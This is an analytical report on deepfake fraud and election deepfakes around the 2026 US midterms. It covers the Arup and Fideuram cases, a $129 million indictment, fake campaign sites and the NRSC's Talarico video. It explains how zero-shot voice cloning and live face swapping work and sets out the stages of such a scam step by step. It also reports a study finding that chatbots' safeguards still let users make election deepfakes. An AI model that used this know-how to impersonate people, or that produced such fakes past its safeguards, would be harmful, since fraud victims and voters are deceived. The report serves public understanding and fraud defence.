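# The October 2026 warnings about deepfake fraud against consumers and businesses

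## What did security experts warn of in October 2026?

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as a relative, a boss or a celebrity and ask for money. Deepfakes are also used for political deception. In 2024 a consultant, Steven Kramer, sent Democratic voters in New Hampshire an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2026, with US midterm elections due on November 3, security specialists warned about both fraud and political deception, and CBS News reported the warning.

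CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* appeared on October 29, five days before the vote. Its author, Megan Cerullo, wrote that advances in AI have made it "a cinch" to create deepfake images, videos and recordings, which raises the concern that criminals could bombard people with realistic scams and spread disinformation. Security experts told the network that fakes using the voices and likenesses of celebrities or candidates can deceive the public. The article's summary also quotes a cybersecurity expert who focuses on political campaigns: "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." Fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake "by one measure", which Cerullo credited to Doppel, a company that sells protection against impersonation.

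Doppel calls its trade "social engineering defense". Social engineering means getting money, or access to a system or account, by deceiving a person instead of breaking software. Biometric Update, a trade publication, quoted Alex Lisle, chief technology officer of Reality Defender, another deepfake-defence company, describing it as "convincing someone to do something that they really shouldn't do". An impersonation scam is social engineering in which the criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts, with or without AI. A stranger who texts a mother from an unknown number, claims to be her son and asks for rent money is running an impersonation scam without a deepfake. If the stranger instead phones her and speaks in the son's voice, the scam includes a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that software builds from a recording of a particular person to imitate them.

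These terms overlap, and people who quote figures about them often switch from one to another. Counts of impersonation scams include many that used no AI, while counts of deepfakes include satire and campaign advertising that defrauded no one.

### Doubt about genuine recordings

The rest of the article is about people who may lose money because they believe a fake call. The campaign expert's remark about questioning everything points to a different harm, which is that people who no longer trust calls may hang up on their real bank or dismiss real footage of important events.

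CBS had covered that problem at greater length on October 4 in *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, which Cerullo's article links to. In it, Ted Koppel interviewed Hany Farid for "Sunday Morning". Farid is a digital-forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known specialists in manipulated media. Koppel opened with the Tomahawk cruise missile that struck an Iranian elementary school in February and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first suggested that the missile could have been another country's, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Koppel brought Farid in at that point. Viewers have to judge whether a video like that is genuine, and assuming that everything is fake is as unreliable as believing everything.

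To promote the interview, CBS used Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. The estimate gives little support to the fraud warnings, because it depends heavily on what counts as fake and as widely viewed, and it concerns what people look at rather than who sends money to whom. CBS News did not include fraud in its list of the conversation's subjects, which covered the toll of studying deepfakes, the use of AI imagery as a weapon, and whether people will ever accept AI agents as replacements for humans.

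### Who gave the warnings, and what they sell

Doppel supplied the one statistic near the top of the CBS article. *The Agentic AI-Native Social Engineering Defense Platform*, from Doppel, describes the company's brand protection, executive protection and simulated attacks. The protection software searches websites, social media, advertisements, app stores, messaging apps and the dark web for signs of impersonation, such as a copied login page or a fake profile of a chief executive. It then links the finds that seem to belong to one attacker and works to get them removed. Language models do much of the sorting, and human analysts check the doubtful cases. Doppel says it takes in over 100 million signals a day and that its median time to take down a phishing domain (a web address that criminals use to collect passwords or card details) is under an hour. The simulated attacks test a customer's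 staff and now include fake Zoom meetings.

Deepfakes are the most vivid part of a wider fraud trade. In November 2025, Biometric Update reported that Kevin Tian, Doppel's chief executive, had told *Fortune* that the company's mission is to stop social engineering attacks and the malicious use of deepfakes, not to eliminate deepfakes themselves. Tian also said that the technology for live, unscripted conversation with a deepfake had improved considerably in the previous few months.

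Defending Digital Campaigns, whose president and chief executive is Michael Kaiser, gives political campaigns free security tools, training and guidance. It does not sell a product to the people it warns, but it has some connection to Doppel. Doppel's *Is That Really Your Candidate?* (2026), a guide for voters from May, calls the group a partner. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations.

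Both had already discussed campaign deepfakes in *How IT pros secure political campaigns in an age of deepfakes*, an article in the trade publication IT Brew. Bobby Ford, Doppel's chief strategy and experience officer, argued that an attacker no longer has to break into a campaign's systems to damage it, because a fake of the candidate that sows "that seed of doubt" can be enough. Kaiser described a more ordinary route, in which a criminal sends a false invoice in the name of a campaign's IT supplier, or uses a deepfake to pose as the supplier, and persuades a staff member to do something that exposes the campaign's data. He said the enormous budgets of some campaigns give thieves a motive. He also noted that some of the material is only partly fake, which makes deepfakes harder to count.

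Ford suggested that campaign IT teams need an additional vendor to protect against social engineering attacks such as deepfakes. Doppel is such a vendor. Kaiser instead recommended "common sense measures" such as passkeys, which let people sign in without a password, and better protection for a campaign's website and social media accounts, since an intruder could use them to post fake content that seems to come from the campaign. The article also includes a deepfake recording of its reporter, Caroline Nihill, which Doppel made. The recording shows that the company could clone a journalist's voice, and it also promotes the company.

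### What a commercial interest does to a claim

Doppel's claims are worth considering even though the company profits when people believe them, because its motive has no bearing on whether they are true. Companies that fight impersonation see attacks that nobody else sees. A firm that has nearly wired money to an impostor has little reason to announce it, but may well tell its security supplier. Doppel (2026) based a February report of predictions on what it describes as an analysis of millions of attacks, and few academics could assemble anything similar.

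A company's commercial interest affects which figures it chooses to publish. It can publish only true figures and still mislead by choosing the broadest definition or the highest forecast. For instance, Doppel's *Deepfake Scams* (2026) cites a finding that 62% of organisations reported a deepfake attack within a year. An attack counts even if an accounts clerk spots it within seconds, so the percentage doesn't show how many organisations lost anything.

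The February report opens by warning that attackers need not break through a firewall when they can synthesise the voice of a company's finance chief. Within two paragraphs it turns to "legacy defenses", older products that guard a single channel and, according to Doppel, cannot cope. A reader could accept the warning about criminals without accepting the claim about Doppel's competitors.

Farid is an academic, but he also co-founded GetReal Security, a company that sells deepfake detection. His estimates are worth considering because he is one of the most experienced people in the field, but they need the same scrutiny as Doppel's, including who measured this, what they counted, and whether anyone without a product to sell has found the same.

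Part of the warning came from the FBI, which has nothing to sell. In mid-October it issued an alert about election scams in which criminals clone candidates' voices to steal money and voter data, according to *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026). Some of Doppel's public advice also does nothing for its sales. Its voter guide advises people to hang up on automated calls and to donate only by going directly to a candidate's website, neither of which requires buying a product.

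### How the warning spread

By October 30 the Turkish state broadcaster had published an item on the same theme, TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka kaynaklı deepfake tehlikesi seçimleri ve tüketicileri tehdit ediyor* ("The deepfake danger from AI threatens elections and consumers"). The newspaper Sabah followed on October 31 with *Yapay zekâ seçimleri tehdit ediyor* (2026; "AI threatens elections"), which credited CBS and added no experts or figures. Cerullo had reported that, by one company's measure, few people can recognise an audio deepfake. The Turkish items, which share a passage almost word for word, make the stronger claim that deepfake images, audio and video are impossible to tell from the real thing. Neither item is independent confirmation, though a reader who saw all three reports might think that three newsrooms had reached the same finding.

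Jessica Barker, co-founder of the security firm Cygenta, spoke at a professional congress in Denver. *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) reports her saying that attackers use cloned voices more often than fake video, which they tend to keep for specific, high-value targets. The CBS article listed images, videos and audio together, but if Barker is right, ordinary households are mostly at risk from phone calls.

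None of this was new in October 2026. The July 2025 SecurityWeek article that described the Biden call already covered political deception alongside attempts to extract company secrets and gain access to company email. The approaching election explains the timing of the October warnings better than any new discovery does.

### Four separate claims

The warnings bundle together four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

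**Fakes are easy to make.** This warning has the broadest support. Lisle said that a gaming laptop and some open-source software are all the equipment needed, according to Biometric Update. Barker, as quoted by Page, said that 12 seconds of audio, or as few as five, can be enough for a very convincing voice clone. Both work in the security business, but the Brennan Center, a policy institute with no security product, reached a compatible result for images. Its researchers tested popular AI chatbots between February and August 2026 and ran follow-up tests in October. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the safeguards still have significant flaws, although the chatbots consistently pushed back when testers put election conspiracy theories to them. However, ease of production is a limited measure of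 danger, because a thief with a perfect voice clone still has to reach the right person, give a believable reason for the request and collect the money.

The same tools can be used for fraud and for election interference. According to Doppel's voter guide, scammers clone politicians' voices from recordings of rallies, press conferences and YouTube videos, then use them in calls that either give a false polling place or ask for a donation. Doppel elsewhere describes fake donation pages alongside fake candidate accounts that post inflammatory statements to keep the candidate's supporters at home. Ford told IT Brew that he would treat attempts to get into a campaign's systems and attempts to influence its voters as "completely separate things", with separate controls for each. This is compatible with Doppel's account, since two crimes can use the same software and still call for different defences.

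One warning was that people cannot recognise deepfakes. Doppel's figure of under 10% fits a weak version of this claim, that most people do badly at it, while the Turkish articles make the stronger claim that nobody can do it because the fakes are perfect. Training might help if the weak version is true but would be useless if the strong one is. Doppel's voter guide seems to lean towards the strong version, at least for voices. It describes an imagined clone of a candidate as "flawless", and its table of warning signs covers the tone of the message, the request, the web link, the sender and the information demanded, but not how the voice sounds. Software may not help either, as most of the chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves. Those were general-purpose chatbots, though, and specialised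 detectors may do better.

**Losses are large.** Doppel's *9 Deepfake Examples That Show What Social Engineering Attacks Look Like* (2026) puts US losses from fraud that uses generative AI on course for $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. That forecast covers every fraud that generative AI assists, including phishing emails written by a chatbot, so losses from deepfakes alone must be smaller. They could be modest even if the other three claims hold, because banks might stop many of the payments or criminals might find that ordinary emails work well enough.

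## How does a deepfake scam work, from the first recording to the payment?

A deepfake scam is mostly an ordinary fraud. A criminal finds someone who can send money, poses as a person the victim trusts, gives the victim a reason to hurry or keep quiet, and tells them where to pay. AI supplies the voice or face, which makes the impersonation far more convincing, but people still have to invent the story and arrange the bank accounts.

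### Copying a voice

A common way to clone a voice from a short recording is zero-shot text-to-speech. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) defines this as voice cloning from a single sample of the speaker, with or without a transcript. "Zero-shot" means that nobody retrains the model on the person it imitates. The model has already learned from many other speakers to turn text into speech, and it uses the sample only to match the person's voice.

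The software first runs the sample through a neural network called a speaker encoder, which converts it into a list of numbers known as a speaker embedding. Engineers train the encoder on recordings of many people, so that two recordings of the same person produce similar lists even when the words differ, and recordings of different people produce less similar ones. The embedding drops most of what the person said and keeps what makes the voice recognisable, such as its pitch and timbre.

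The user then types a sentence, and a second network generates speech that fits both the text and the embedding. Many recent systems start from random noise and refine it in steps until it becomes speech. Another approach gives the model the sample itself and its transcript, and has it continue speaking in the same voice. When *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) compared the two approaches on an English test, the continued recordings resembled the speaker slightly more closely but contained slightly more wrong words (1.68% against 1.49%).

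Researchers also use embeddings to measure the resemblance. They compute one for the real recording, *a*, and one for the clone, *b*, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. On the English test, *Confucius4-TTS* reports a score of 0.700 for clones made without a transcript. In October, *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) reported raising another system's score from 0.664 to 0.685. The score is not the percentage of listeners a clone would fool. Even two genuine recordings of one person score below 1, because nobody sounds exactly the same twice, so *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) also compares each clone with the average of four clips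 of the speaker.

Naturalness is harder to measure. The October paper uses software that predicts how natural a recording would sound to people. For *VoiceDesigner* (2026), researchers asked 110 trained listeners to rate 25 recordings each, on a five-point scale, for how closely the timbre and speaking style matched the original. The listeners rated the paper's own system above rival systems on both, but this doesn't tell us whether a daughter would mistake the clone for her father on a bad line. Test conditions also tend to be favorable. The four-clip comparison used studio-quality recordings and sentences of five to 16 words. A ten-minute argument is a harder test of a clone, although a poor phone line may hide some of its flaws.

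Speech generated from typed text suits anything a criminal can prepare in advance, such as a voicemail or the soundtrack of a video. It is awkward in conversation, because someone has to type each reply while the victim waits, or let a chatbot write it. With live voice conversion, the fraudster talks instead of typing, and the software changes the voice but keeps the words, rhythm and emphasis. A skilled liar can therefore interrupt, sound impatient or answer an unexpected question in somebody else's voice.

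The drawback is delay, because the software needs to take in a little speech before it can convert any, and a pause after every question would soon seem odd. Typed systems have become quicker. The October paper tested a version of one system that needs only four refining passes and had a word error rate of 1.33% on a Chinese test. But those figures don't measure the delay on a live call, which also depends on the connection and on how much speech the converter needs at a time.

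### What "three seconds" means

Warnings about voice cloning often mention that three seconds of audio are enough. The figure probably comes from a Microsoft research paper of January 2023, which described a model that could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample after training on 60,000 hours of other people's speech. Later estimates, including Jessica Barker's, are also measured in seconds. Siwei Lyu, who directs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) that "a few seconds" now suffice for a convincing clone, complete with natural intonation, pauses and breathing noise.

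The claim is roughly right about the length of the sample, but people tend to take it to mean more than that. Three seconds of someone reading aloud can convey their pitch and timbre, but not how they laugh, how they sound when they are frightened, or what they call their sister. The model fills those gaps with what it learned from other people. The result may pass in a short call about an emergency but fail in a long chat between relatives.

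The minimum amount of recorded material a scammer needs hardly matters for company fraud, because hours of recordings of executives are publicly available. It matters more for people who have posted only one short video.

### Faces and video calls

Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body. The software tracks an actor's expression and head position in each frame and draws the target's face making the same movements. Lip-syncing starts with real footage of the target and redraws the mouth to match a new soundtrack. Lyu explains that recent video models separate information about a person's identity from information about motion, so they can apply the same movement to different people. The faces are also steadier, without the flicker and the warping around the eyes and jaw that used to give fakes away.

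A criminal can prepare either kind of footage in advance and play it into a video call as though it came from a camera. They can redo it until it looks right, but they can't use it to answer questions. With a live deepfake, the fraudster talks on camera while software replaces their face with that of the person they are impersonating. The software has a fraction of a second to produce each frame, and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

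After criminals used deepfakes to rob the engineering firm Arup, its chief information officer, Rob Greig, made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. "It wasn't particularly convincing", he said in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), but he was surprised by how far he had got. He gave that interview in February 2025, and the field changes quickly. By that December, Lyu expected scammers to move from fixed videos to "responsive avatars" during 2026, and expected entire video-call participants to be synthetic. The August 2026 paper on text-to-audio-video models adds voice cloning from a single clip to a model that generates sound and pictures together.

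Criminals can buy deepfake software instead of following this research themselves. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime identified more than ten sellers advertising it on Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, The Record reported.

### From choosing a target to moving the money

Doppel, which sells protection against these attacks, describes five stages in *How Deepfake Scams Work and How Enterprises Can Verify Identity* and argues that defenders can detect signs of the attack at each stage. The sequence fits the documented cases.

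The best target for a scammer is someone with the authority to send money, who need not be senior or rich. In a company, this is often someone in the accounts department. Scammers can learn who reports to whom from professional networking profiles and find the names of real deals and partners in press releases. None of this requires AI, though a chatbot can speed it up.

**Gathering recordings.** Executives speak on earnings calls, at conferences and on podcasts, so the people employees are most likely to obey are also among the easiest to clone. This is the first stage that a scam without a deepfake would not need.

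Scammers usually make first contact in writing. In the cases below, they sent an email, a WhatsApp message or a meeting invitation. The fake voice or face tends to come later, once the target has begun to reply and may be having doubts.

**Applying authority and urgency.** In *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026), JPMorganChase describes the scammer's aim as gaining trust and creating urgency. This aim is old, and JPMorganChase attributes mainly the new speed and scale to AI. The deepfake matters most at this stage because it seems to confirm that the caller is the boss. The scammer still needs ordinary deception to explain why the employee shouldn't ask a colleague. In company frauds, the usual explanation is secrecy: there is a confidential takeover, and the employee has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

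The deceived victim makes the payment personally, which banks call an authorised payment. Passwords and login codes don't prevent it, because the victim is allowed to use the account. The criminals usually receive the money in a mule account, a bank account that someone has lent or sold to them, and move it on within hours or days.

Criminals can steal enormous sums without AI. The chief executive of a Singapore-based firm transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the company's chairman on WhatsApp, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). The loss was larger than Arup's, and the outlet's summary mentions no deepfake. A few days earlier, IBTimes UK had covered a bigger theft that reportedly involved a voice clone. *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reported that the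 Italian private bank Fideuram sent out $108 million, of which about €36 million was still missing, in a scam that used a fake chief executive on WhatsApp and a clone of a lawyer's voice.

### The Arup case

Arup is a design and engineering firm based in London. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message was about a secret transaction, the South China Morning Post reported. The employee was suspicious at first. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) says his doubts faded when he joined a video conference and saw the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

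The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the message had invited him to an encrypted meeting with four to six members of staff. It also reported that the finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, told him to transfer funds to different accounts, and ended the meeting in a hurry.

All the other participants were fake, according to Baron Chan, the police officer who presented the case, as quoted by Kong in *'Everyone looked real'*. Chan said that criminals had fooled people in one-to-one video calls before, and the police publicised this case because it was the first of its kind in Hong Kong. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts over about a week. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the UK head office, according to Fortune (2024). Police received the report on January 29.

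Chan told reporters that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to the news site HKFP (2024). The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, confirms this police account. The fraudster gave instructions, ended the meeting under some pretext, and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. People often retell the case as though the employee had chatted with live deepfakes. The World Economic Forum's introduction to its interview with Greig, for instance, describes the employee as "talking to" them.

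The raw material came from YouTube and other public sources, but accounts of what the criminals did with it vary. IBTimes UK's *Company Loses $25 Million in Deepfake Scam* reported that Chan believed they had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices, which sounds like lip-syncing or even simple dubbing. China Daily (2024) described both real people's faces superimposed on other footage and video synchronised with pre-recorded voices. Chan's version is the more direct evidence. In either case, the best-known deepfake fraud needed no live fakery. This would also explain the hurried ending, since the criminals could not use a recording to answer questions.

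An Arup spokesperson confirmed the outline to Fortune in May 2024, saying that the criminals had used fake voices and images but had not got into any of the company's internal systems. Greig later called the scam "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said it was not a cyberattack in the purest sense. The police had made no arrests when they announced the case. By late 2025 they were still investigating and nothing new had emerged about the attackers, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

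Greig did not discuss payment approvals in the interview, so the missing checks have to be inferred partly from the order of events. The employee contacted head office after the last transfer, but a call to a known number before the first would probably have ended the fraud. Arup or its banks could also have questioned any of the 15 payments, which went to five accounts in a week. It isn't clear whether anyone else at Arup had to approve them. A question during the meeting might also have exposed the recording, but a junior employee is unlikely to interrupt a finance chief in front of several colleagues, and the criminals presumably counted on that.

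In May 2024, three months after the police announcement, an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a UK finance chief and joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The employee sent almost HK$4 million. The Hong Kong police believe the criminals had again altered public videos and played them in the meeting.

In March 2025 a victim in Singapore took a call from a supposed lawyer, signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of their company's chief executive, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). The next day the victim transferred more than $499,000 to a mule account, and the criminals moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered more than S$670,000, roughly the whole sum.

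### The $129 million indictment

The fullest recent account of such a scheme comes from prosecutors in New York, who announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on November 5, 2026. The prosecutors accuse them of taking part in a scheme that took about $129 million from companies around the world. The three were arrested in Spain and the UK between June and September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. No court has convicted any of them on these charges, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny the allegations, according to Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*.

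The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). The group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments, the Associated Press reported in *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An employee received an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal, then a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes their face. The supposed executive referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated and who eventually gave the payment instructions.

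Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, read the indictment and found that the lawyers' names were generally real, so an employee who looked one up would find a real attorney at a real firm. Soall allegedly posed mainly as UK lawyers and worked from a handwritten script, part of which dealt with employees who might want to know which colleagues they could talk to.

AI may have done little of the work in this fraud. Prosecutors allege that the group used it to imitate lawyers as well as executives. But an employee who has never met the lawyer doesn't know what he should sound like, so a confident actor would have done nearly as well as a clone. Heaton, who runs a technology consultancy, argues that the second voice was there to stop anyone from checking the first. He attributes the fraud's success to payment procedures that let a convincing voice authorise a transfer, rather than to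 the quality of the fakes. Prosecutors have not explained how the imitation worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), so nobody outside the case can judge how good the fakes were or whether they were live.

Most attempts seem to have failed. Prosecutors itemised losses totalling $31.9 million for six victims, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If the other victims lost as much on average, about 24 companies paid, out of thousands that the group approached. That is a rough guess, and the number would be higher if prosecutors picked out the largest losses. Even with a few hundred victims, most targets would have kept their money.

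The money allegedly went to accounts in nine countries and then into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say Hazan boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years, over three times the proceeds of this scheme. If the boast was true, Hazan also laundered money from other crimes, and the laundering business would exist without deepfakes.

The indictment describes one of the failed attempts. On October 8, 2024, an employee at a large New York investment firm received an email, apparently from the chief executive, through an electronic signature service. It included a non-disclosure agreement and the name of a lawyer to call. Edelson (2026) reported in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that the employee believed the email and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment. About a month later, the Rhode Island bank lost its $2.7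 million to the same approach.

Employees at both firms believed the story, but the New York firm's back office stopped the payment. Brinsa notes that the indictment mentions the back office in only half a sentence and does not explain its decision. The account may have been new or the sum unusual. The impostors had targeted the employee who could authorise the payment, and the staff who stopped it had probably never heard the chief executive's voice on the phone.

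## Are the tools that threaten elections the same ones used for fraud?

CBS News treated scams and election disinformation as two results of one advance in AI. The two overlap most directly in scams that use a candidate's name to collect money or personal data. But many of these scams rely on a copied website or an ordinary email and don't need a deepfake.

### Scams that use the election as bait

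The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), an October 15 alert, describes four schemes. Criminals ask for donations to a political action committee (PAC), a group that raises money for candidates, but have no connection to it and keep the money. They sell campaign merchandise that never arrives. They run "investment pools" that promise a guaranteed payout after a candidate wins, and offer investors a larger share for recruiting others. They also send texts or emails telling people they are not registered to vote, with a link to a fake state registration page that collects their details for identity theft.

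According to the alert, scammers use AI to produce "highly realistic voices, images, and written messages" that impersonate candidates, campaigns, government bodies and people the victim trusts. The FBI says this realism makes the schemes harder to detect and more likely to cause losses. The alert gives no example of a cloned voice, and scammers can run the false registration scheme with only a message and a web page. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024) described the same four schemes without mentioning AI. Cloning candidates' voices, the subject of the headline on Markovic's article, is therefore the newest and least detailed part of the warning.

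The FBI gave no count of victims or losses. It wrote that scammers "could exploit" the midterms and that similar schemes had previously exploited state and local elections. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes totals yearly, so official figures covering the weeks around the November 3 vote will probably not appear before 2027. Those figures may still miss much of the fraud, because a donor to a fake PAC, unlike a buyer whose hat never arrives, expects nothing in return and may never find out.

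The evidence about fake campaign shops is better. In July, *Donor beware* (Eppley, 2026) reported on research by WhoisXML API, a company that supplies data on web domains. The company found more than 62,000 domains, registered since September 2025, with apparent links to US campaigns. Many belonged to the candidates, who buy misspellings of their own names to stop other people from using them, and speculators had bought others to resell. About a fifth appeared fraudulent. A fifth of all the domains would be more than 12,000 sites, but the newspaper's summary of the study mentions hundreds, and the researchers had confirmed only 12 live look-alike shops. The highest traffic figure in the article is roughly 1,500 visits to one site in June.

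These shops sell T-shirts and yard signs, accept donations of up to $1,000 and collect the buyer's name, address and phone number. The researchers tied dozens of suspicious sites to two email addresses, so a few people may run much of the trade. Alexandre Francois, who worked on the study, said AI makes such pages faster to build. This use of AI helps fraudsters but doesn't involve imitating anyone's face or voice.

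The security company Check Point (2026) counted about 1,300 new domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January. Between April 13 and May 14, it counted about 1,140 and 4,010, respectively. The combined total rose about 21%, entirely because of the increase in "vote" domains. Check Point cautioned that the number of registrations alone does not establish malicious intent. TechRadar (2026) nevertheless headlined its article *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live*. During the 2026 tax season, Check Point had flagged one in ten new tax-related domains as malicious or suspicious. If the same proportion applied to election domains, about 500 of those registered in the spring period would be malicious or suspicious.

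Election officials were also careful. Tobias Read, Oregon's secretary of state, called the finding "certainly something to watch" but said the registrations may not be nefarious (Landers, 2026, *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats*). Kathy Boockvar, a former secretary of the commonwealth in Pennsylvania, found the growth concerning but also worried that the report could frighten voters.

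Check Point also found leaked logins for donation platforms on criminal markets, including about 9,500 for ActBlue, which Democrats use, and 6,500 for WinRed, its Republican counterpart. Check Point told Landers that the logins came from malware that copies passwords saved on people's own devices, and did not confirm a breach of ActBlue. A thief with a donor's password can log in as that donor without imitating anyone. Check Point sells monitoring for leaked passwords and look-alike sites, so it gains from concern about both.

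Some election-themed phishing was certainly under way. In April the Federal Voting Assistance Program, or FVAP (2026), told election officials that criminals were sending emails that imitated its newsletter and contained links meant to collect information or install unauthorised software. Max Gannon of the email security company Cofense told Markovic that elections give criminals a ready-made lure that takes little skill to use.

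### Deepfaked politicians in scam adverts

The clearest overlap between political deepfakes and fraud was on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identified 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,000 adverts in Meta's category for social issues, elections and politics. Some of the adverts used deepfakes of President Trump, Elon Musk, Bernie Sanders or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to promote nonexistent government payments. The group classed an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria, such as offering a benefit that fact-checkers had identified as fake or having multiple complaints from people who said they were victims.

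One advertiser, Relief Eligibility Center, changed the words in footage of a speech Trump gave in the White House Rose Garden so that he seemed to promise $5,000 to every American. It aimed the advert at people over 65 in more than 20 states. The advert cost $2,500 to $3,000 and reached an estimated audience of more than a million.

The 63 advertisers spent $49 million in total on Meta's platforms, including on adverts without deepfakes. The adverts presumably earned them something, since they kept paying for them, but the total doesn't show how much victims lost. The adverts were meant to defraud people rather than change votes. They featured politicians because people recognise and trust them, which is also why false investment adverts feature celebrities.

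### A campaign deepfake made in the open

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released an 85-second deepfake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The synthetic Talarico looks into the camera and reads the real candidate's old Twitter posts about race, religion and transgender people, adding admiring remarks between them such as "oh, I love this one too". Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these remarks (*Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*).

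The NRSC openly announced that it had used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words", and in its transcript it attributed the lines to "AI Talarico". The transcript also includes the admiring remarks, which were not Talarico's own words. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the video was legal and ethical but had no comment on the added remarks.

The words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost the entire video, in small and mostly faint type in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, the forensics researcher, told Dale that he had missed them on first viewing and that most people would not immediately know the video was fake. Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* called the label "all but invisible". A clearer label would not address Farid's other objection, that watching a candidate read a post affects viewers differently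 from seeing the text, even if the post is genuine.

At least two more fakes of Talarico followed. Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, showed him singing in a dress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reported that the campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, released another realistic version in September, which altered some of Talarico's wording. Democrats have made deepfakes too. California governor Gavin Newsom posted a video of Trump crying in handcuffs, though much of Newsom's AI material is plainly satire. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that a review of public adverts found Republicans using the technology more often.

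### How many election deepfakes are there?

Estimates of election-related deepfakes in the United States in 2024 range from a few dozen to more than 200. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 28 incidents reported in the news that year, according to Gibson (2026) in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 36 deepfakes related to the 2024 US elections. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 images, videos and audio clips from social media between May and December. The larger number is consistent with the others, since one incident can produce many clips and most clips never make the news.

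Surfshark recorded 34 US incidents in the first nine months of 2026, already 21% more than in all of 2024. Part of that rise could come from journalists paying more attention to deepfakes. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans* cites a Cybernews count of 156 incidents over two years, which covers fakes of serving US officials, whether or not the fakes related to an election.

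None of these counts measures the amount of fraud. Surfshark found that 84% of the election deepfakes with a known channel had spread on social media, with the rest spread through phone calls, messaging apps and websites. A phone call to one bookkeeper using a cloned voice would be counted only if a reporter heard about it.

### What political and criminal deepfakes have in common

Campaigns and criminals use the same techniques. The fake Trump advert put new words into genuine footage of a public figure, and the Hong Kong police believe criminals did the same with videos of Arup's executives. Like fraudsters, the makers of election deepfakes often use synthetic voices. The German Marshall Fund found AI-generated audio in 69% of the cases it tracked. However, neither the NRSC nor the FBI names a product, so the evidence for shared techniques is stronger than the evidence for a shared supplier.

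Politicians and executives appear in plenty of public recordings that can be copied, but most private people do not. The election warnings therefore apply better to fraud that imitates executives and celebrities than to fraud that imitates relatives.

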